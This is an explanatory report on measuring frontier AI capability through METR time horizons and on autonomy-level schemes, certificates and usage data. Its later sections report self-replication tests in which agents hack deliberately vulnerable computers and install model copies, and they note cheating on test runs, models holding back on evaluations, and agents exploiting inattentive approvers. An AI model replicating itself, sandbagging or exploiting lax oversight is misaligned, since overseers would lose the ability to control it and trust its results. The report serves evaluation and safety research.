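METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the answer. The version of the set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take a person between a few seconds and about 30 hours. A long task counts as one task only if it is hard to split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

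METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. Usually about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

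METR next uses a small practice set to work out which tools and prompts suit the AI system, then runs the system six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. If the system takes twenty minutes to finish a task that takes humans two hours, it still gets credit for a two-hour task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, p, from the task's length in human time, t:

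p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^k, so the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length. This model is a logistic regression on log task length.

### One model's numbers

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Its odds of success were therefore one to one at about 720 minutes and four to one at about 70 minutes. If the odds are proportional to task length to the power −k, then (720/70)^k = 4, and k = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.6), or about two-thirds.

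| Time a skilled person needs | Success the curve predicts for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 87% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 100 hours | 22% |

The curve is very shallow. The model fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour, yet it should still finish one in three that take a working week. A "12-hour time horizon" in a safety framework is therefore poorly defined without a success rate, since the same model has a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a five-minute horizon at 95%.

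The five-minute figure is much less reliable than the 12-hour one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and k, so it can't fit the short tasks and the long ones separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the better results flatten the whole curve, and it describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". Results on short tasks can also distort the 50% horizon. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The resulting curve is steeper and passes 50% sooner.

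The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, success would halve every 12 hours. The 95% horizon would then be 53 minutes instead of five, and success on 40-hour tasks would be 10% instead of 33%. That curve is probably wrong for this model, because it puts the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, far from METR's estimate. But a safety case that needs 95% reliability needs measurements at 95%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result, since one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed at 99%.

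The 50% figure describes average success across tasks of a given length, but it can be misread as the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern reduces what someone could gain by retrying. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, five attempts would give at least one success 97% of the time. With its actual pattern, five attempts would succeed on only about two-thirds of the tasks, even if it had an even chance on each task in the mixed third. However, GPT-5 is far more reliable than 50% on the tasks it always completes, and a dangerous task could be one of them.

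### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its old measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

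If the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the figure would have reached about 68 hours by November, rather than 27. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or 12 hours was an overestimate, which is possible given the wide uncertainty around that figure. A developer with a threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the task set too, or remeasure older models whenever the set changes.

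METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, because automating AI research would require judgement as well as coding. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another account, METR called the designs borderline useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

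Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But a 27-hour time horizon applies to work with a checkable answer. If a threshold for automated research used only this horizon, models could cross it while still being unable to choose a worthwhile experiment.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace a large share of office workers, although the tasks are unlike most office work. METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, with clear instructions, no colleagues and an automatic check. METR's follow-up found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running the automatic check, since code that no maintainer would accept can still pass every test.

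The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. For the best models on September 1, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The central estimates from internal use are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the METR horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

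Those ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from Epoch AI's index of general capability. Small errors in k also change an 80% horizon a lot when the curve is this shallow. And staff sometimes ask an agent for something impossible, which lowers its success rate however capable it is. None of these problems seems likely to account for a 33-fold gap by itself, so a horizon on clean tasks probably greatly overestimates how long a task an agent can handle at work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

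METR's main reply is that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. Transformer's critic answers that those domains share the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. If the errors are correlated, agreement across domains adds little evidence for the trend.

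The time a task takes people also predicts its difficulty for AI less well outside software. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found the same on a broad range of workplace tasks. Time is therefore a reasonable measure for cyberattack or automated AI engineering, where the test tasks resemble the dangerous activity. For a threshold on a capability such as persuasion, a developer would first have to show that tasks taking people longer are also harder for the AI.

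### Whose hours

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors know no more about a task than a new employee would. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than such contractors on maintenance tasks from METR's own code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take the person who wrote the code 12 minutes. METR says its times probably overestimate how long experts need in their normal jobs, and that a two-hour horizon means two hours of work by someone with little background in the project.

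The published horizons are calculated as if these human times were exact, even though few people tried each task and some times are guesses. A reanalysis from the end of November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), added this uncertainty and carried it through to the results.

- The confidence intervals around horizons widened by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the average, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
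- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, the doubling time doesn't change. Each horizon h becomes c × h, and its logarithm becomes log c + log h, so the whole line on the chart moves up or down but keeps the same slope. The error does affect whether a model reaches a threshold set at a fixed number of hours. For Opus 4.6, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction means that a horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours.

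At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. An evaluator who badly misjudged how fast people work would get the date a model crossed the threshold wrong by about that long. Whether that error is tolerable depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The error would grow with task length, so recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

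### Hours are not equal steps

METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If minutes were units of capability, that one update, a gain of 426 minutes, would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress since the first computers. Lewis treats this as a reason not to read hours as amounts of capability. With the 80% horizons, the update would be worth about 40% of all earlier progress, which is less extreme but still hard to believe.

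Lewis argues that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the share of METR's tasks it solves, with each extra six percentage points corresponding to about one doubling. A model family that gains points at a steady rate will therefore show exponential growth in hours. The likely cause is that the time a person needs rises exponentially as problems get harder, from seconds for a multiplication table to weeks for someone with no training who has to learn enough for a graduate exam question. On this view, the exponential curve partly reflects how human working time grows with difficulty, and the same results look like steady progress on a logarithmic scale.

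Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. They found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The five-minute 95% horizon for Opus 4.6 falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where the time a task takes a human does little to predict whether an AI will succeed.

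Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published trend almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of the systems' ability at this kind of task, even if its labels in minutes and hours are partly wrong. Lewis's objection that ability at test tasks isn't the same as capability still applies.

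This argument is a weaker objection to safety thresholds than it might seem. Only an early-warning threshold depends on distances, and the relevant distance is the number of months between the warning and the danger line. If the danger line is at 40 hours and the warning at 10, they are two doublings apart, which is 7.2 months at the current rate. Calculating this doesn't require deciding how much "more capable" a system at 40 hours is than one at 10.

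The calculation assumes that the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data and finds that they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. The past trend is also somewhat uncertain. Lewis suspects that METR's own test contributed to the acceleration of 2024, although the acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's measures. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks come from a different collection from most of the others, and this collection of short tasks seems to separate strong models from weak ones less sharply. A constant rate of improvement would therefore have looked like an acceleration as models moved on to the longer tasks. A developer who relies on a seven-month warning should probably re-estimate it with every new model and leave a margin in case the trend is faster.

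### Running out of hard tasks

The reliability of a horizon estimate depends on the tasks of about that length, and very long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 came out days later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

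An analyst's small decisions also matter more when a test is nearly saturated. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but people have to do them first so that they can be timed. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Models also improve while the tasks are being written. If the next set takes a year to prepare and horizons keep growing tenfold a year, it will have to measure models with horizons of 270 hours. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. METR could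 use experts' guesses instead, but then the human times would be least reliable at the lengths where the threshold is likely to be.

Money won't solve the whole problem, because a very long task may not be a single task. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a team can often finish a month-long software project sooner by dividing it up, while splitting an hour of debugging among several people wouldn't help. A project that takes one person a year may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

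Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who don't understand the whole could take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of how long one person would work. That would fit long projects better, but timing whole teams would be even more expensive. Difficulty also might not keep rising with human time beyond the tasks METR has tried. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten again, as it does for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

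### What a low score can rule out

Developers mostly use dangerous-capability tests to show that a model is still below a threshold, so low scores matter more to them than high ones. Test tasks are artificially clean, which makes a low score more informative. If a model can't break into a simple practice network even with clear instructions and unlimited retries, it is unlikely to break into a real one with defenders watching. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could break into a real network, which may contain obstacles that the test leaves out.

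A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, the model did not hold back, and the tasks resemble the danger. A short time horizon on software tasks is very weak evidence of how much a model could help with biological weapons, and the average can conceal a single unusual skill. The number of tasks also matters. Suppose a model fails all 31 of the longest tasks in METR's 2026 set. If those tasks were a random sample of such work, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be about 9%. That limit is reassuring if one success in eleven attempts would do little harm, but not if a single success would be a catastrophe and the attacker can choose among many targets.

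These arguments need tasks that the model fails. If a developer had set its threshold at a 50% horizon of 40 hours before testing Opus 4.6, the test couldn't have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, because the central estimate was 12 hours but the interval went up to 66. The result wouldn't have shown that the model was dangerous either. As models solve more of the tasks, the lower end of the interval rises and the upper end can no longer be estimated, because no remaining task is hard enough to set a limit.

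Evaluators then need other evidence of a model's limits. Anthropic's automated tests couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the company's next capability level, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic kept out of the published version.

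METR has also tried a test with no pass mark. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task can distinguish between models for as long as someone can make the program faster, even if every model would pass a test of whether it could speed the program up at all. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, and a developer cannot tell from a 1.8-fold speed-up over an older model whether the newer one has crossed a danger line.

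## Setting a level by how much a system does without supervision

METR measures a system's time horizon in tests where nobody interrupts it and nothing real is at stake. In ordinary use, the same system may have to stop and ask permission every few seconds. Anyone who sets a level based on supervision therefore has to specify whether it refers to what the system could do alone or what people let it do alone.

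### One model, two settings

Permitted autonomy and able autonomy can differ widely, as they do in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user can also start it with a setting that turns off all permission requests, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Changing the setting takes seconds and moves permitted autonomy from near the bottom of any scale to near the top, without changing able autonomy. A better model raises able autonomy but not permitted autonomy, since under the default settings it still has to ask before each command.

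Test settings can distort a measurement of how much a system is able to do without supervision. If testers leave requests for human approval on and nobody answers them, the agent stalls and scores zero, however capable it is. To measure what a system could do, testers have to turn the requests off and provide the tools it would have in real use, preferably on an isolated computer.

Who can push a system past a threshold also depends on whether the threshold refers to what the system is able to do unsupervised or what it is permitted to do unsupervised. Raising the first takes improvements to the model or the tools around it. A user can raise the second by changing a setting, and a thief who steals the model's files can choose any settings. A developer therefore can't show that a model is safe to store on a poorly protected server by pointing out that its product asks for approval before acting.

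### From undersea equipment to cars

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the idea of grading autonomy to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. At the bottom level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

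This scale describes who makes the decisions, not how good they are, so a computer that ignores everyone is at level ten even if it chooses badly. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale to distinguish types of automation as well as levels, so that it could describe a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves the decision to a person.

The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 1 car helps with one part of driving, such as steering. A Level 2 car handles both steering and acceleration, but the human still counts as the driver. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person has to take over when it can't continue. At Level 4 the car handles its own failures, and at Level 5 it can do so anywhere.

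Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, note that these levels depend on where the car may drive, who does the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who takes over, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the car may drive. A car that needs no driver within one city therefore stays at Level 4 even if it never has an accident.

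The driving standard has the advantage of covering a single activity. People broadly agree on what driving includes, and "anywhere" means any road that a human could manage. A coding agent, however, might fix a web page and then move a customer's money, and nobody has a full list of the settings it might work in.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many of the studies the department had funded and considered them counterproductive.

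One complaint was that the military services had misread Sheridan's scale, which describes how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment. The services had treated its levels as milestones in a plan to develop a machine that needed no people.

The task force also objected that a machine doesn't have a single level of autonomy. An unmanned aircraft might hold its course by itself while a person controls the camera, and the division of work can change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

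Its third complaint was that designers trying to reach a higher level on the scale add functions to the machine and neglect the people who work with it. The resulting systems are brittle, and the military needs extra staff to deal with whatever the designers didn't foresee. The task force found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft. It wanted designers to ask instead which decisions to give to the computer, at which stage of a mission and for whose benefit, and what the system would lose in exchange. For instance, an algorithm that finds the best route in expected conditions may perform poorly in unexpected ones.

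These objections are mainly to using levels as a design goal, which is different from using them to set a safety threshold. But the second objection fully applies to AI agents. A coding agent might read any file without asking, need approval to install software, and have no way to publish its work. An average of these levels would be meaningless, so a threshold would do better to refer to the most consequential thing the agent can do without approval.

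The task force also believed that levels encourage unnecessary fear, because people supervise every autonomous system to some degree. That fairly described military drones in 2012, but not a program that copies itself onto a stranger's computer, an ability evaluators now test for.

### The user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the main current scheme for AI agents, sets an agent's level by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is the autonomy an agent is permitted, which the paper treats as a design decision separate from capability. The same agent can therefore operate at any of the five levels with the same model and tools.

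| User's role | What the coding agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests code as the user types and explains a slow database query when asked | Plan and control all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then rewrites the queries while the user shrinks the images | Edit the plan and the code, or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work, but asks whether customers could tolerate prices that are a minute out of date | Give advice, pause the agent and request changes |
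| 4. Approver | Makes the choices itself and stops only for a missing password or before changing the live site | Supply what is missing, and approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | Finds the fault, repairs it and releases the new version, working around any obstacle | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse because the agent stops to ask the user in both. A user acting as a consultant says what they want, while an approver can only accept or reject a choice the agent has already made. *Defining AI Agents* sets these levels beside Google DeepMind's autonomy table, where "consultant" is Level 2 and refers to the AI. A contract that requires "consultant-level autonomy" would therefore need to specify which scale applies.

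Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Reaching Level 5 therefore does not in itself make an agent dangerous.

A low level also doesn't guarantee that a person is in charge, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. A Level 1 agent may take all its orders from a Level 5 agent, in which case both would be labeled correctly even though no human was directing either of them. Anyone using the scheme for safety should probably require the approver to be a person, or at least rate the whole group of agents together.

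The TrustX framework adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. This works as a first way to sort agents if someone also considers what each agent can access.

### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would give the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will stay at or below the stated level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for altering databases, it would have to renew the certificate, because the agent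 would face new situations in which it ought to ask.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates partly because they see a flaw in safety frameworks. Several frameworks have set thresholds at the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money. Suppose one agent earns money by itself, while another fails alone but succeeds if its user clicks "approve" once. A criminal would readily give that approval, and Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents carry similar risks. A test of unaided success would still put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

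A certificate applies only to the settings it describes, and it can't stop a user from changing them, for example by removing the approval step. Certificates could help a hospital decide which agents to allow on its network, but they wouldn't help a developer decide how well to guard the model's files, because whoever stole the files would ignore the certificate.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen pass mark, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks alone, 80% with approvals and 92% with advice. A pass mark of 50% puts it at Level 5, a pass mark of 75% at Level 4 and a pass mark of 90% at Level 3. Because the level depends on the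 pass mark, the two need to be reported together, as a time horizon is with its success rate.

This procedure also mixes the two kinds of autonomy. An excellent agent that always waits for approval fails the first round, and so does an agent that isn't good enough to do the work. A single level doesn't distinguish between them, but the users' records of what help they gave can, because they show whether users only had to click to approve or had to explain how to do the job.

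### Reading permissions from the code

An evaluator can learn a good deal about permitted autonomy without running the agent at all. Cihon and colleagues inspected applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making AI agents. They rated five features of each application as allowing lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- the actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running any code
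- its environment, from a restricted container to the user's own machine with internet access
- how agents pass work to one another, from a fixed sequence to exchanges with no set end
- how often they consult a person
- what a person can see of their work

Many of the ratings come from a single line of code. For example, one AutoGen setting controls whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

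Three researchers rated ten applications. They put eight in the highest category for actions and seven in the highest for lack of human involvement. Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how much autonomy agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the defaults to run code outside the protective container.

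The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about actions (0.30), because developers can add their own tools that are hard to assess from the framework's settings. This weakness matters because the actions an agent can take largely determine how much harm it could do.

Some arrangements are also hard to rate even when everyone understands the code. In Dream Team, one of the ten, one agent consults a person but the agents doing the work do not. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suspect the answer depends on which actions need approval.

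Inspection takes little effort and carries no risk of an accident during the test, so evaluators could apply it to thousands of agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did something similar, using published descriptions to sort more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools into five autonomy levels. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. The institute didn't check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed, and a published tool may have no users, so the results show what tools are on offer more than what people allow agents to do.

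### What users allow in practice

Usage data can fill that gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and in the service through which other companies use its models. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused more on the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

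Turn length would make a poor threshold. A model's turns get shorter as it becomes faster, because it finishes the same job sooner. An agent that splits the work among several copies of itself also finishes sooner, although it does more per minute without supervision. Average turn length also depends on who is using the product, as the fall in January suggests.

The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models. If users were giving Claude more freedom only because it had become more capable, the curve should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because METR measures human working time and Anthropic measures the model's running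 time. The smooth curve is better evidence for the overhang than the gap between the two numbers. If the overhang is real, people could give models much more autonomy without any new release, and a developer that tests only new models would miss the change.

People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without any approval | about 20% | over 40% |
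| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with beginners checking each action in advance and experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the numbers don't show how closely anyone was watching. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise when the approvals stop even if people became no more attentive. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

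Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches, which would briefly make the user a consultant. A session can therefore move between levels without anyone changing the settings. The Defense Science Board's task force observed something similar in aircraft during a mission.

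In the traffic from other companies, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Supervision was thus less common on tasks where mistakes are harder to spot. In a sample of almost a million actions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These averages are reassuring about ordinary use, but safety thresholds usually concern rare cases.

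Claude assigned all of these labels, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the conversations by hand. Anthropic also couldn't see what its customers did with the results, so a human may have later reviewed some of the actions that looked unsupervised. The data come from one company, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

### Whether a system could keep itself running

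Usage data can't show what a system would do without a user. To measure capacity for autonomy at that extreme, evaluators usually test whether a system could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running there. Permissions are irrelevant to this danger, because a system that has escaped, or that a criminal has deliberately released, can act without approval.

In a 2023 pilot, METR's researchers tested four simple agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

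The UK AI Security Institute followed in 2025 with RepliBench, which divides replication into smaller abilities. Its 20 evaluations include simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks and buying cloud computing time. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

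A system that averages 60% on separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to complete every stage, as with the linked tasks of a job. With four independent stages at 60% each, it would complete the whole sequence 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid being noticed. The models' weakness at the later stages would lower that figure, though being able to retry after a failure would raise it. The UK AI Security Institute considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted.

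Later tests combined the steps. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a series of computers, install a working copy of a model on each and continue from there. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time in May 2025, and within a year Opus 4.6 reached 81%. Claude has no access to its own files, so the test measured its ability to spread Qwen, a model whose files anyone can download. Palisade had also deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control by itself.

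In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether small models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that small models could complete the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. When Anthropic removed some of the security obstacles, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the sequence. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

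Ordinary computer worms have spread without human help for decades, so copying alone isn't a sign of great ability. In Anthropic's account, an AI model differs because it could work out how to get into unfamiliar devices, and no central switch would turn all the copies off. A useful replication threshold should therefore depend on whether a system can adapt when its first method fails.

A level based on self-replication should also distinguish one successful copy from a growing population. The population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shuts it down. Palisade's 81% doesn't measure that average, which also depends on how many real machines are as weak as the test machines and how fast their owners remove the copies. But the tests do make replication much harder to rule out. In 2023, a developer could point out that its model failed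 nearly all the steps. With a recent model, the developer would have to argue that the real world is harder than the test and show by how much.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more risks arise. They reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can also bring benefits, such as more help for less effort. But mistakes can compound over many steps, and an agent with broad access can delete files or spend money in ways that look like a person's normal activity.

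Mitchell and colleagues use a five-level scale based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue against developing agents at the fifth level, because at lower levels developers control the code an agent can use and can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code may find ways to act that nobody thought to block.

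This line differs from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. A coding agent that writes and runs new code all day has the key feature of Mitchell and colleagues' highest level, even if its user is an active collaborator. The calculator agent that runs unsupervised is at or near Feng and colleagues' top level but well below Mitchell and colleagues'. Legislators who wanted to ban "fully autonomous agents" would have to choose between the two definitions, and a strict reading of Mitchell and colleagues' might cover much of the software that programmers now use every day.

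Mitchell and colleagues base their case for keeping people involved partly on a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify giving up this kind of check. Others reply that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence, compensate for human errors or help solve global problems. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a system with human-level general intelligence should remain under some human control.

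A harder objection for them is that a person may approve an action without really checking it. The people who caught the false alarm had a second source of information and a strong reason to look at it. A programmer who has clicked "approve" 50 times in an afternoon may have neither. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and reports that people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, which is enough time for the habit to form. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about approvers at Level 4, and add that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit the approver's inattention.

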